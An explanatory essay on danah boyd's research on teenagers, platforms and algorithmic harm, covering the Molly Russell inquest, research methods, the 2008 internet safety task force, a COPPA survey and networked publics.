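# danah boyd's Research on Youth, Data and Platforms and How It Explains Harm from Algorithmic Systems

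## danah boyd's work and the question of what causes harm

danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, is an American researcher who studies how people live with technology. Since the early 2000s her subjects have included teenagers on social media, the making of official statistics and the companies behind artificial intelligence. Much of the work bears on harm from algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, predicts or generates, together with the data and the people it depends on: the feed of a video app is one, and so is a program that sorts job applications. When such a system hurts someone, engineers and regulators often look for the cause in the software. boyd usually looks first at the social setting in which people build and use it.

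She came to that view from computing. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Brown University in 2000 and a master's at the MIT Media Lab in 2002, according to her curriculum vitae (boyd, 2013). In an interview with ACM (2022), the computing society, she recalled mapping networks of people who emailed each other and being disturbed by how much their digital traces revealed. Her 2008 Berkeley doctorate was about American teenagers and the sites where they gathered online. Data & Society's *danah boyd* describes the change of field as "retraining under anthropologists". Microsoft Research hired her in 2009, which sceptical readers may consider when her work takes blame off platforms. In 2013 she founded Data & Society, a non-profit research institute. She now holds the Geri Gay chair of communication at Cornell University, according to the World Economic Forum's *danah boyd*,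 and in 2026 she published a book on the US census.

### One death and four explanations

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in north London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. The inquest ended almost five years later, and the coroner, Andrew Walker, described what led up to her death in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022). Molly had become depressed, and the depression had worsened into an illness. The platforms' algorithms at times produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which she had never asked for. Much of what she saw concerned self-harm and suicide. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged talking to people who might have helped. She turned to celebrities for support without realising how unlikely a reply was. The platforms did not verify age at sign-up, and parents could not see what their children were viewing.

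Walker found it likely that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This wording places the posts among the causes, but it does not specify how much they contributed beyond that minimum or whether she would have lived without them. At least four explanations fit his account.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that bears her name, blames the design of the feed. Its *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale* reports a test of teenage accounts that had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. The researchers judged 97% of the recommended videos they watched on Instagram Reels to be harmful, and 96% of those on TikTok. The fuller report, *Pervasive by Design* (2025), describes the danger as cumulative, arising from the large volume of harmful posts that a child is shown and watches over time. The charity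 also objects to AI-generated search prompts that TikTok shows to people watching recommended videos. This is good evidence about what reaches a teenager who already lingers on such posts, but it does not show how many teenagers get to that point or how watching the posts affects them.

A company chose the ranking rule. *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a paper by the campaign groups Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech, lists ways recommenders may add to risk and links several of them to the pursuit of engagement. According to the groups, feeds amplify "borderline" posts, which the platform itself rates as more likely to break its rules, because people react to them. Users who provoke the strongest reactions then reach more people, which skews what everyone else can choose from. If the groups are right, an engineer could fix the ranking rule and commercial pressure could later undo the fix.

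boyd's own answer to a case of this kind predates Molly Russell's death. boyd, Ryan and Leavitt, in *Pro-Self-Harm and the Visibility of Youth-Generated Problematic Content* (2011), reviewed the research on teenagers who post about hurting themselves. Self-harm is often a way of coping, they found, and it correlates with family troubles and with physical and sexual abuse. It was also common: in a school survey across seven European and other countries, 13.5% of girls and 4.3% of boys reported at least one episode. The posts, on this view, are a visible sign of distress that exists anyway. Deleting them treats nobody, and it may push the people who write them to places where no one can reach them.

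In 2011 there was little evidence on whether the posts themselves did damage, as boyd and colleagues admitted. In one survey, members of self-injury sites said they had hurt themselves less, or no differently, since joining. But college students with no history of eating disorders ate less and showed more disordered behaviour after viewing websites that promoted such disorders. The argument is also harder to apply to Molly Russell, because the article deals mostly with communities that young people sought out and wrote for themselves. For those communities, it was reasonable to ask whether the site made people self-harm or merely attracted people who already did, but that question is less relevant when a feed delivers the posts unasked.

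Another possible cause of harm is a lack of help. boyd and colleagues cite estimates that only 3 to 15% of people who self-injure seek medical care, and they wanted clinicians and social workers to use online visibility to find the rest. They approved of a plan by MySpace, then a large social network, to send messages of support to self-injury groups instead of banning them. Walker also saw absent adults as part of the problem, but the remedies he had in mind were linked accounts and parental access to what a child views. Other young people may provide some of the missing help. Anna Lavis and Rachel Winter studied how young people engage with self-harm posts, and ACAMH's *Online self-harm content might provide peer support to young people* summarises their work for mental health professionals.

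These explanations are compatible. The feed probably did more harm because of the depression, and it also increased the number of those posts the person saw. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about which part to change.

### Five terms

An algorithmic system is usually part of a sociotechnical system, an arrangement of technology, people, organisations and rules, none of which produces the outcome alone. In Molly Russell's case, the algorithmic system includes the recommender, the posts, the viewing records and the staff who maintain it. The sociotechnical system also includes her family and school, the advertisers, the health service and the law on age checks. Researchers can use both terms to describe what they study without committing to a theory of what causes what.

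Technological determinism holds that a technology's design by itself fixes its social effects. Baym (2010), a communication scholar, writes that determinists see technologies as active forces that enter societies and that people can hardly resist. boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, summarizes the theory as "if x, then y" and finds it among both enthusiasts and critics. For example, "social media will connect the world" and "social media will destroy democracy" are both determinist claims. According to *Acting Upon Us*, an essay on AI and determinism, the idea persists in public debate although most scholars of technology have given it up.

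Most of them instead hold a view called the social shaping of technology, in which people, firms and laws shape what a technology becomes, and the technology in turn shapes what people can easily do. One branch, the social construction of technology, concentrates on the early years of an invention. In *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, boyd (2025) uses its standard example, the bicycle. Early makers disagreed about what a bicycle was, and the design with two equal wheels and a seat between them won out through a struggle among competing visions, not because it matched an abstract idea of the best machine. Scholars in this tradition call the end of such a struggle "closure". boyd thinks that AI has not reached closure and that the companies would like everyone to believe it has.

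An affordance is a property of a technology that makes some actions easier or more likely without compelling them. Lasade-Anderson and Sobande, in *Ideology as/of platform affordance and Black feminist conceptualisations of 'cancelling'*, trace the word to the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal. The designer Donald Norman later applied it to the perceived and actual properties of designed objects. McVeigh-Schultz and Baym, in *Thinking of You*, place the concept midway between determinism and social constructivism. So does boyd (2010), in *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics*, where affordances "do not dictate participants' behavior" but do configure the setting in which people act. A feed that starts the next video automatically makes it easy to watch forty in a row, but whether someone does so, and how it affects them, also depends on other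 factors.

boyd does not conclude that technology has no effects. In the 2024 essay she argues that a new technology changes the odds of different futures, as a bridge does for a city or chemotherapy for a patient. That is still a causal claim, and it leaves room for a ranking rule to matter a great deal. She has sometimes gone further. Talking about the dangers of technology to ACM, she said that "the problem isn't the technology itself" and that the response must not focus on the technologies. The second position does not follow from the first. If a feature raises the odds of an injury, changing the feature is one obvious way to lower them, and how well that works is something to measure case by case.

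### Technical and sociological accounts

In a technical account of harm, the cause is a model, its data, its objective or a product feature, and researchers look for a fix there, whereas in a sociological account the cause lies in the relations among people, organisations and technology. Most documents combine the two, as Walker's report does freely, but each account leads researchers to different work.

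| | Technical account | Sociological account |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit studied? | A model, a ranking rule or a feature | A group of people, or an institution, and the technology it uses |
| Where is the cause placed? | In design choices, training data or the goal the software pursues | In circumstances, incentives, norms and unequal power |
| What counts as evidence? | Audits with test accounts, error rates, experiments that alter one feature | Interviews, long observation, documents, history |
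| What is the remedy? | A different ranking rule, better data, filters, age checks | Treatment and support, changed incentives, stronger institutions |

Over the years, boyd's unit of analysis has grown from teenagers and their friends to a whole industry. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) introduces a paper with Janet Vertesi and others that treats AI as an economic and political project rather than "a set of technical artifacts".

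An audit can hold everything fixed except the account's behaviour, so it shows clearly what a feed delivers, but it doesn't show how teenagers respond. Fieldwork can show their responses but cannot easily isolate the feed's effect. This gap matters even for a simple count of harmful videos, because the same material can affect people differently. As boyd and colleagues point out, a personal story of self-injury may trigger one reader and prompt another to seek help. A reviewer who labels the story harmful is therefore guessing about who is reading. That guess is safer when the account belongs to a child and the feed delivers dozens of such posts.

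The remedies are more alike than they appear in the table. boyd wants policymakers to stop seeking "solutions" and instead intervene as a doctor does, by acting on the available evidence, watching for side effects, checking whether the treatment worked, and then adjusting. Such an intervention could include changing a ranking rule, as long as policymakers don't then declare the problem solved.

### A taxonomy that joins the two

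Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, tried to give both camps one vocabulary. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world, and they hold that such harms arise from the interplay of technical components and social power. To find out which harms researchers had described, they collected 85 articles from a computing database and another 125 items through citations and targeted searches, then excluded 38. Two researchers read the remaining 172 works and gave each kind of harm a label, or code. The team sorted the codes into five categories:

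- Representational harms occur when a system reproduces demeaning or false beliefs about a social group. Searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people.
- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group. Software that matches candidates with employers may rank men's résumés above those of other applicants.
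- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control. A woman who had left a controlling partner learned that a second person was using an app to connect to her car.
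- Societal harms build up across institutions, public knowledge or the environment. Automated accounts can spread propaganda and create a false impression that many people agree with it.

Machine-learning researchers already had standard names for the first three categories, which yielded 14, 11 and 10 codes. Interpersonal harms yielded 66 and societal harms 68. These numbers measure how many different ways researchers described harms, not how often the harms occur. Most of these descriptions fell outside the standard machine-learning vocabulary, in areas where sociologists tend to work.

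What happened to Molly Russell would count as an interpersonal harm, under the sub-type "diminished health and well-being". It might also count as a loss of agency, which Shelby and colleagues say includes the way feeds can promote harmful identities, such as those linked to disordered eating. They expect such overlaps. They also noticed that machine-learning papers often mention harm as a reason for the research but seldom study it, while social scientists focus on harm and tend to examine a single type.

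Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on academic work with a mainly Eurocentric outlook, and they warn that any list can stop practitioners from imagining harms that are not on it. Eight of the eleven authors gave Google as their affiliation. A larger limit is that the taxonomy does not establish what causes the harms. Shelby and colleagues maintain that technical fixes alone cannot remedy them, but their definition makes social dynamics part of every harm, and a review of how researchers describe harms could not test the claim. A company that applied the taxonomy to a video feed for teenagers would know to look for diminished well-being, but learning how much of it came from the ranking rule would require changing the rule and measuring the effect on the teenagers.

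## How the research is done and what it can show

boyd has seldom been able to change a platform's ranking rule and see what follows. Most of her evidence about teenagers comes from ethnography: she spends long periods among them, watches what they do and asks them to explain it. She also helped lead a review of other people's research for the state attorneys general, and she ran a national survey of parents with three colleagues.

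### The teen fieldwork

The fieldwork behind boyd's *It's Complicated* (2014) ran from 2005 to 2012 and covered eighteen states. It centred on 166 formal interviews, which the book dates to 2007–2010, although its appendix lists one from December 2006. Alice Marwick, another social media researcher, conducted some of them. boyd's methods chapter, *Making Sense of Teen Life* (2016), reports 144 interviews by boyd and 21 by Marwick, with wider fieldwork in 21 states and the District of Columbia. These small differences don't affect the book's argument. The work continued from boyd's dissertation, *Taken Out of Context* (2009), a two-and-a-half-year ethnographic study. She also took part in a three-year team study, which Ito, Baumer and colleagues (2009) published as *Hanging Out, Messing Around, and Geeking Out*.

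boyd first planned to find teenagers on MySpace and then meet them. But parents, police and the news media were telling teenagers that any stranger online might be a predator, and she was a stranger online. "They think I'm creepy," she told the Library of Congress (2014). So she worked through local informants, such as teachers, librarians and youth workers, and asked them for a wide range of "typical" teenagers. She asked them to leave out local stars and the children of academics and technology workers.

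In each place she looked up census figures, drove around, and visited the mall and a school game if she could. She read local teenagers' profiles and kept up with the music and television they liked. Using a technique from the linguist Penelope Eckert, she asked teenagers to map who sat where in the school lunchroom, and learned from the maps which cliques she had not yet met. She kept adding communities until she felt she had reached saturation, the point where new interviews reveal no new patterns.

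Most interviews took between 90 minutes and two hours, and boyd paid in advance so that nobody had to stay for the money. She rarely followed her script, and the question she asked most often was "why?" One 16-year-old in Los Angeles, whom she calls Keke, gave short answers until they talked about parties. Keke then explained that gang boundaries determined which friends' houses she could visit, and that someone had shot her brother in front of her after he crossed the wrong one. These boundaries help to explain why a teenager might see friends online, and a questionnaire about screen time would probably not have covered them.

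### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to find out what an action means to the person doing it. In 2005 an admissions officer at an Ivy League college phoned boyd about an applicant from South Central Los Angeles. The applicant had written an essay about leaving gangs behind, but his MySpace profile was full of gang insignia, and the officer wanted to know why he would lie. boyd suggested that he might be performing gang membership online to stay safe at home. She never met him, so her explanation remained a guess. But her fieldwork had given her another way to read the profile, which the officer had not considered and could have checked.

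Interviews reveal uses that a designer would not predict. A boy in North Carolina told boyd that he posted his more intimate thoughts on Twitter, which anyone could read, because fewer of his classmates were there than on Facebook. Interviews can also show the steps by which one thing leads to another. For example, a parent keeps a girl at home, her friends are online, and so she spends the evening online.

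One well-documented teenager who uses a technology without the predicted effect is enough to refute a determinist claim that the technology always has that effect. But most serious claims about harm are only that a feature makes an injury more likely, and a teenager who came to no harm is not evidence against them.

Measuring how common or how large an effect is requires other methods. boyd did not choose her 166 interviewees at random, and even a random sample of that size could miss a rare harm. If a harm affected one teenager in a hundred, there would be about a 19% chance (0.99^166) that none of the 166 had experienced it. If it affected one in a thousand, the chance would be about 85%. Interviewing until saturation, when new interviews stop adding new information, does not solve this problem, because a researcher can reach that point long before she meets someone with a rare and serious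 injury.

Interviews also cannot establish what would have happened without the technology, yet *It's Complicated* contains claims of this kind. In its closing chapter, boyd writes that technology "neither creates nor prevents harmful things from happening", though people can use it as a tool for either. The interviews support a narrower claim, that many troubles teenagers showed online had roots offline. A researcher would have to compare cases with and without the site to learn whether some of those troubles would have been milder without it.

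boyd has pointed to one. In a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *danah boyd on freaks, geeks, queers, and lying to the US Census*, she called the Covid school closures a "natural experiment" on bullying. Online bullying fell sharply when pupils stayed at home, she said, so school must be the main site of cruelty. A fall of that kind would be good evidence that online bullying depends heavily on school. It would not tell us how much a platform adds to the bullying when schools are open, and the closures changed much else in teenagers' lives at the same time.

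Talking to teenagers also reveals little about why a company ranks posts as it does. A researcher can study that through institutional ethnography, the long-term study of how an organisation works. The sociologist Dorothy Smith, who developed the method under that name, began with people's daily work and traced how forms, rules and reports tied it to decisions made elsewhere. At a platform company, an ethnographer might sit in on product meetings for a year, note which numbers the company uses to decide whether a change goes ahead, and ask who chose them. boyd's later fieldwork on the US census is broadly of this kind. The method can show how a warning about a feature failed to pass from one department to another, but it cannot measure the feature's effects on users. It also depends on access, which an organisation can refuse or withdraw.

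### The 2008 task force

Warnings about predators, which had closed off MySpace as a way to recruit teenagers for research, also led to an official inquiry. State attorneys general agreed on safety principles with MySpace in January 2008, and the Internet Safety Technical Task Force followed in February, according to the Berkman Center's *ISTTF Final Report*. The centre, at Harvard, directed the work, with boyd as a co-director and chair of the research advisory board. The members included child-safety groups, sellers of age-verification software, and MySpace, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, whose own products were under discussion.

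The attorneys general had asked how far technology could make young people safer. The task force decided it first had to know what the dangers were. Its literature review, *Online Threats to Youth* (Schrock and boyd, 2008), divided them into solicitation, harassment and problematic content. These correspond roughly to contact (someone approaches a child), conduct (what young people do to each other) and content (what a child sees), the categories other child-safety researchers use.

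The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's final report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), contradicted the common picture of the predator. In the police cases that researchers had studied, the victims were typically past puberty and knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. The report still called this an abhorrent crime. Young people reported sexual solicitation by other minors more often than by adults, and the most frequent threat was bullying, mostly by peers. The task force also reviewed 40 safety technologies and found many promising, but advised the attorneys general not to endorse any.

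Some attorneys general were unhappy with the findings on risk. According to the news report *Internet Safety Report Released*, Martha Coakley of Massachusetts said she did not want to downplay the danger from predators, and that the internet keeps changing. She had a point, since the task force itself acknowledged that much of the research on police cases predated social networks, the sites it had been asked about, and it urged police to share more data. By contrast, a task force member writing on the day of release, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), called the report a major step forward. The task force did not present the report as the view of all its members, and it printed their separate statements in an appendix.

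The report's account of who gets hurt has lasted longer. It says that a young person's psychological make-up and family circumstances predict risk better than the use of any particular medium. This can help a social worker decide whom to visit, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding about causes. Suppose every teenager in a town uses the same site, and the site doubles everyone's risk. Family trouble would then be a good predictor of which teenagers get hurt. Use of the site would not predict this at all, because they all use it, even though the site would be responsible for half the injuries.

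The gap between research and public warnings has persisted. *Youth Internet Safety Education* (2022) compared the messages of 12 safety programmes with review articles on the harms those programmes addressed, and found apparent mismatches, particularly on sexual exploitation and sexting.

### A survey about a law

A survey can supply the percentages that fieldwork lacks. In 2011 boyd used one to examine the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law that requires commercial sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Facebook and many other companies avoided the requirement by banning children under 13, but millions of children joined anyway by lying about their age. If they were doing this without their parents' knowledge, stricter age checks might give parents more control, as the law intended. But if parents were helping them, the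 ban was obstructing the people the law was meant to empower.

boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, surveyed 1,007 American parents with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. The polling firm Harris Interactive collected the answers online over ten days in July. The parents came from a panel of people who had agreed to take surveys, and the researchers weighted the results to match national figures on income, education, race and other traits.

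| What parents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their 10-year-old had a Facebook account | 19% |
| Their 11-year-old had one | 32% |
| Their 12-year-old had one | 55% |
| They helped create the account (parents who knew their child joined before 13) | 68% |
| They would allow a child to join a service under age in some situation | 78% |
| Parents should have the final say over their child's use of online services | 93% |

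Ignorance of the rule explains little of why parents helped underage children join Facebook. Of the parents who had helped, 90% knew that there was a minimum age, though many parents were wrong about what it was. Conversations before the survey had suggested that parents saw the limit as a judgement about maturity, like a film rating, and did not connect it with privacy. The survey supported this, as only two parents mentioned privacy when asked to explain the limit in their own words.

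The survey refuted the idea that most underage users were deceiving their parents, but it could not show what children's lives online would have been like without COPPA. boyd and colleagues cite European research which found that more children under 13 generally joined where the leading site had no age limit, so age limits may have kept some out. They also mention an early study that found a significant decline in the data sites collected about children after COPPA. They recommend that lawmakers avoid privacy rules based on age, but the parents surveyed were more divided. Some 89% wanted Facebook to have a minimum age, which they put at 14.9 on average, and 57% preferred limits on data collection even if sites responded by banning children.

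### Does a feed make teenagers lonelier?

An ethnographer, a survey researcher and an experimenter would each study this question differently. Loneliness here means the feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. The studies and numbers that follow are invented.

The ethnographer spends a school year with forty teenagers. She sits beside them while they scroll and asks them to talk through the previous evening. One girl watches videos because her friends live across town and nobody will drive her. A boy has stopped answering his friends' messages because scrolling the feed takes less effort. The ethnographer has found that loneliness can lead to scrolling, as it did for the girl, and that scrolling can lead to loneliness, as it did for the boy, but she does not know how many teenagers fit each pattern.

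The survey researcher draws 2,000 teenagers at random, gives them a loneliness questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, and finds that heavy users of the feed are lonelier. Both the girl and the boy would add to that correlation, so it doesn't show whether the loneliness or the scrolling came first. Asking the same teenagers again every six months would show which usually does. Even then, a third event, such as a falling-out with friends, could cause both.

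The experimenter recruits 1,000 teenagers and randomly assigns half to keep the ranked feed and half to see only friends' posts, newest first. After eight weeks, each teenager has two possible scores, Y(1) with the ranked feed and Y(0) without it. The effect on that teenager is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person gets only one feed. But because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates the average effect. If the ranked group averages 42 and the other group 40, the estimate is two points, with a margin of error that depends on how much the scores vary.

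An experiment can estimate a feed's average effect, which an ethnographer cannot, but the average can mislead. If the feed raises the scores of a tenth of teenagers by ten points and lowers those of another tenth by ten, the average effect is zero and the feed looks harmless. An experimenter who had read the ethnographer's notes would know to compare the effects on teenagers who can meet their friends in person and those who cannot. The experiment also leaves everyone else's feed the same. If ranked feeds have drawn teenagers away from the park, changing one girl's feed will not bring her friends back. Assigning whole schools to one feed or the other would come closer to measuring such effects, but it would cost much more and probably require the platform's help.

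### Objections to the fieldwork

boyd depended on informants to choose whom she met, and some of them chose badly. Many wanted to show off their most impressive teenagers. One refused to introduce her to any who were not white, although white pupils made up only 47% of the local school, because she thought that boyd would be unsafe in their neighbourhoods. The lunchroom maps helped to expose gaps like this. boyd also argues that a researcher can understand how a wider population thinks by listening carefully to varied people, and that quantitative researchers can then measure what she describes. It is a fair defence of her claims about the range of teenage life. It does less for a sentence like "By and large, the kids are all right", from the preface to *It's Complicated*, which is a claim about proportions.

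boyd's ethical concerns left another gap in her research. She has a duty to report abuse of minors, and she had seen that a visit from social services does not always help a teenager. She therefore steered interviews with minors away from subjects that might lead to a disclosure, though she still learned of two cases. Her decision deserves respect, but it meant that the interviews tended to avoid this part of family life, and the task force had identified family circumstances as one of the better predictors of who is at risk online.

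People also misreport what they do. One 16-year-old boy made up stories for over an hour. boyd caught him because she recognised the television plots he was borrowing and because she asked the same questions more than once, but she might have missed a better liar. She also compared what teenagers told her with what she saw at school and online, which most surveys cannot do.

Platforms' logs would have recorded what a teenager saw and for how long, but boyd worked mostly without them. A teenager cannot report a post she has forgotten or explain why the software picked it. boyd responds that online traces mislead people who don't know the setting, as the profile with the gang insignia may have misled the admissions officer. She is right that outsiders can misread what a trace means, but a log can still establish what a teenager saw. Showing teenagers their logs and asking about them would address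 both problems.

The age of the interviews is another limitation. MySpace had nearly vanished by the time *It's Complicated* came out, and boyd told readers not to let the outdated examples distract them, because socialising, self-expression and struggles over privacy would outlast any site. Her argument is plausible for sites where teenagers mainly talk to people they know, as most of her interviewees did, but weaker for feeds of recommended videos by strangers, which few of them can have had in mind in 2010. In 2026, boyd held focus groups with teenagers about AI. A researcher could also use the original interview questions and the lunchroom maps with teenagers who have grown up with recommended video feeds.

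## Networked publics and teenage life on early platforms

Most of the teenagers boyd interviewed used MySpace and early Facebook mainly to talk to people they already knew. She calls such sites networked publics, though she has since argued that they no longer exist in this form. In 2010, she defined networked publics as publics restructured by networked technologies. Each is both a space and the "imagined collective" of people that forms as they use the technology, just as "public" can refer to a town park or to the people who feel they belong there.

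Members of a networked public alternate between watching and performing, whereas an audience attends to the same text or performance and doesn't have to respond. Early internet users understood a community as a group gathered around an interest, such as Middle East politics or programming, but the pupils of one school on Facebook might have only the school in common. A social network is the pattern of ties between people, whether or not they use a website. A networked public also includes people who have no tie to the speaker, such as a stranger who reads a profile and leaves no trace.

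boyd and her co-author Nicole Ellison defined the software separately, in 2007. A social network site lets people make a profile, list the users they are connected to, and browse other people's lists. Teenagers usually pictured their audience as the people on their own list, even when many others could read the page.

### Four affordances and a quarrel

Suppose Ruth, a 15-year-old, thinks her friend Carla has repeated a secret and calls her a liar in the school corridor. A few people hear it, and by Friday the two have made up. Now suppose Ruth writes the accusation on Carla's Facebook page instead. In *It's Complicated*, boyd names four affordances of social media that would change what happens next.

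Persistence means that what people post lasts. On Friday the accusation is still there, so Carla can reread it and show it to Ruth, who can no longer pretend that she said something milder.

Visibility is the potential audience for a post. Most sites shared posts widely unless the user took steps to prevent it, so interactions were "public by default, private through effort". Three hundred classmates and cousins may see what Ruth wrote, and with so many people watching, both girls will find it harder to back down.

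Spreadability is how easily people can pass content on. Another pupil pastes the accusation into a text message to the hockey team, and Ruth can then delete her post but not the copies.

Searchability is the ability to find content. A year later, someone who has just met Carla searches for her name and finds the accusation, but nothing about the secret or the reconciliation.

As boyd points out, none of these properties is new, since letters have always lasted and gossip has always spread. The properties can also help. Carla's mother might learn nothing from Carla's sullen face at dinner, but she could see the post and ask about it.

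Teenagers often called a quarrel like this "drama", which boyd and Marwick define as conflict that people perform in front of an engaged audience, often on social media. The teenagers kept the word "bullying" for cases in which someone repeatedly torments a person who is different or weaker. This difference can affect adults' counts of online cruelty, because a parent may call the quarrel bullying when neither girl would.

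boyd's list has changed over the years. In 2010 it had replicability and scalability in place of spreadability and visibility. Replicability includes the fact that nobody can tell a digital copy from the original, so the pupil who forwarded Ruth's words could have made them crueller first. Scalability is the possibility of a huge audience, with no guarantee of one. In the article *Why Youth Heart Social Network Sites* (2007), boyd had also counted invisible audiences as a property of these sites, but by 2010 she treated them as an effect. The list is best read as a summary of what mattered on the sites she was studying.

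### Three dynamics

According to the 2010 chapter, the affordances create three conditions users must cope with, which boyd calls dynamics. One is that the audience becomes invisible. Posts last and others can find them, so people can read them unseen, long after the writer has gone. Summer, a 15-year-old in Michigan, contrasted this with a park, where "you can see when there's people around you" and quickly change the subject.

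A post that many people can see over a long time may reach groups its writer would normally address separately. boyd calls this context collapse and takes the idea from the media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz. His example was Stokely Carmichael, a civil rights activist of the 1960s who spoke in one style to Black congregations in the South and in another to white political leaders. On radio and television he had to choose one style, and his choice won over Black activists but alienated white listeners.

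Hunter, a 14-year-old in Washington, DC, had a similar problem on Facebook. His friends at a selective school shared his taste for Pokémon and old video games, while his cousins mocked it. His older sister replied to jokes he had meant for his friends. He thought his way of talking made clear whom he was addressing, but when boyd asked how his sister was supposed to know, he admitted that it might be hard. He ended up saying less and blocking some relatives from seeing some posts.

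Context collapse depends on who has joined a service as well as on its affordances. Hunter got into trouble partly because his friends and family were on the same site. If his sister had used only MySpace, the same lasting and visible post would not have brought the two groups together.

The line between public and private blurs when speakers cannot see their audience or keep groups apart. Ruth might write a post for Carla and a few friends that anyone can read. A message to one person stops being private if that person forwards it. Teenagers still wanted privacy, and boyd rejects the conclusion that it is dead. But their control over it was limited, because what others know about a person also depends on what friends disclose. boyd calls this idea networked privacy.

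### The college applicant

The Ivy League applicant whose MySpace profile was full of gang symbols shows how these conditions can hurt someone. His essay for the admissions committee was about leaving gangs. boyd guessed that he had made the profile for classmates, relatives and neighbours, who might have shunned him for wanting to go to a famous university. She cites the sociologist Paul Willis, who argued in the 1980s that young people who try to change their social standing often risk alienating their home community.

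The committee found the profile by searching for his name and could read it because it was visible. Because posts persist, he might also have posted the symbols before he decided to leave, a possibility boyd does not raise. He had composed both the profile and the essay for readers, so neither could show for certain what he wanted. The dates of the posts or a call to his school might have helped.

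Hiding the profile with a privacy setting would not have worked if the applicant needed his neighbours to see the symbols. Keeping teenagers' profiles out of search engines could have protected him, as could requiring admissions officers to ask applicants about anything troubling they find online. Identifying the problem as context collapse is therefore not enough to decide whether to change the software or the institution.

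### The argument of *It's Complicated*

In the book, boyd goes beyond single posts to explain why teenagers spend so many hours online. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Teenagers want time with their friends, away from adults.
2. Adults have restricted where teenagers may go and how much free time they have.
3. Platforms are among the few places left where teenagers can gather.
4. Much of what looks like addiction or danger therefore has its source outside the platform.

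Her fieldwork is good evidence that teenagers want to be with friends. Tara, a 16-year-old in Michigan, called her use of Facebook "kinda like an addiction" but said she would much rather see people face to face. At a school football game in Nashville in 2010, boyd watched teenagers largely ignore their phones after using them to take photographs and find one another. The parents in the stands paid more attention to their phones than the teenagers did.

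boyd documents the restrictions on teenagers with statistics as well as interviews. In 1969, 48% of American pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade walked or cycled to school, and a family member drove 12%. By 2009, 13% walked or cycled and a family member drove 45%. boyd also cites curfews, loitering laws, and malls that turn away groups of teenagers. One 15-year-old in Iowa said her mother organised "98%" of her daily routine. The evidence that children's independence had declined is solid, but the travel figures mostly concern children younger than boyd's interviewees, and they do not measure time with friends.

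It is less certain that platforms were the only places teenagers had left to meet friends. This was largely true for Amy, a 16-year-old in Seattle who went home after school every day to look after her sister and was rarely allowed out. She said she would go anywhere with her friends, "just not home". Others may have gone online because they liked it there. A researcher could compare the time spent online by teenagers with strict and relaxed parents, or by teenagers in one town before and after it introduced a curfew. If boyd is right, teenagers with more freedom should generally spend less time online.

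Restrictions may send teenagers to a site, but they do not fully explain why teenagers stay. Lilly and Melanie, two friends in Kansas, described how a comment on MySpace led them to someone's list of top friends, then to those friends' profiles, and eventually to people in Tennessee. Melanie said five hours could pass this way. "You just get sucked in," said Lilly. boyd suggests this may be what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi calls flow, a state of complete absorption. She concludes that most teenagers are, if anything, "addicted to each other", but Lilly and Melanie were looking at strangers' profiles, which they reached through a list that MySpace had put on the page.

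Andrew, a student in Nashville, stayed on Facebook until two in the morning and felt that it was controlling his life. After he closed his account, he found it harder to keep up with what his friends were doing. His friends' presence on Facebook made it hard to leave, as boyd would expect, but the site's design may also have helped keep him up.

The evidence on danger is also mixed. According to boyd, teenagers consistently reported more stress from bullying at school than online, which suggests that much of the problem lies offline. But she accepts that technology made some abuse worse. Amanda Todd, a 15-year-old Canadian, died by suicide after a stranger stalked and blackmailed her and classmates tormented her. In that case, boyd writes, technology enabled people to do "more sustained harm".

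### MySpace, Facebook and "white flight"

During the 2006–07 school year, boyd noticed that teenagers had stopped asking one another whether they were on MySpace and started asking "MySpace or Facebook?" She first wrote about the split between the two sites' users as a matter of class, in the blog essay *Viewing American class divisions through Facebook and MySpace* (2007). In a later chapter, "White Flight in Networked Publics?", she examined the racial language that teenagers used to explain it. The title refers to the movement of white Americans to the suburbs as Black residents moved into cities.

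Kat, a white 14-year-old in Massachusetts, hesitantly told boyd that MySpace was now "more like ghetto". She said that all her white classmates had switched to Facebook and that the people still using MySpace were Black. Anastasia, a 17-year-old in New York, said the "honors kids" at her school had been among the first to move. A Californian boy wrote that "the higher castes of high school" had gone to Facebook. Connected Learning Alliance's *The Rhetoric of MySpace vs. Facebook* (2009) quotes an adult who, commenting on a newspaper article, compared MySpace to the other side of the tracks, a place to visit for fun but not to live.

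Many teenagers gave technical reasons for choosing between MySpace and Facebook. In *The Not-So-Hidden Politics of Class Online*, boyd (2009) quotes some who liked Facebook's unlimited photographs, faster pages or simpler layout. She argues that such features cannot explain how teenagers divided between the sites, because people with access to both left MySpace at different rates depending on their background. Opinions of the features also differed by social group. Facebook users called decorated MySpace profiles gaudy, while MySpace users liked the "bling" and found Facebook sterile. The most common reason teenagers gave for their choice was that their friends used the site.

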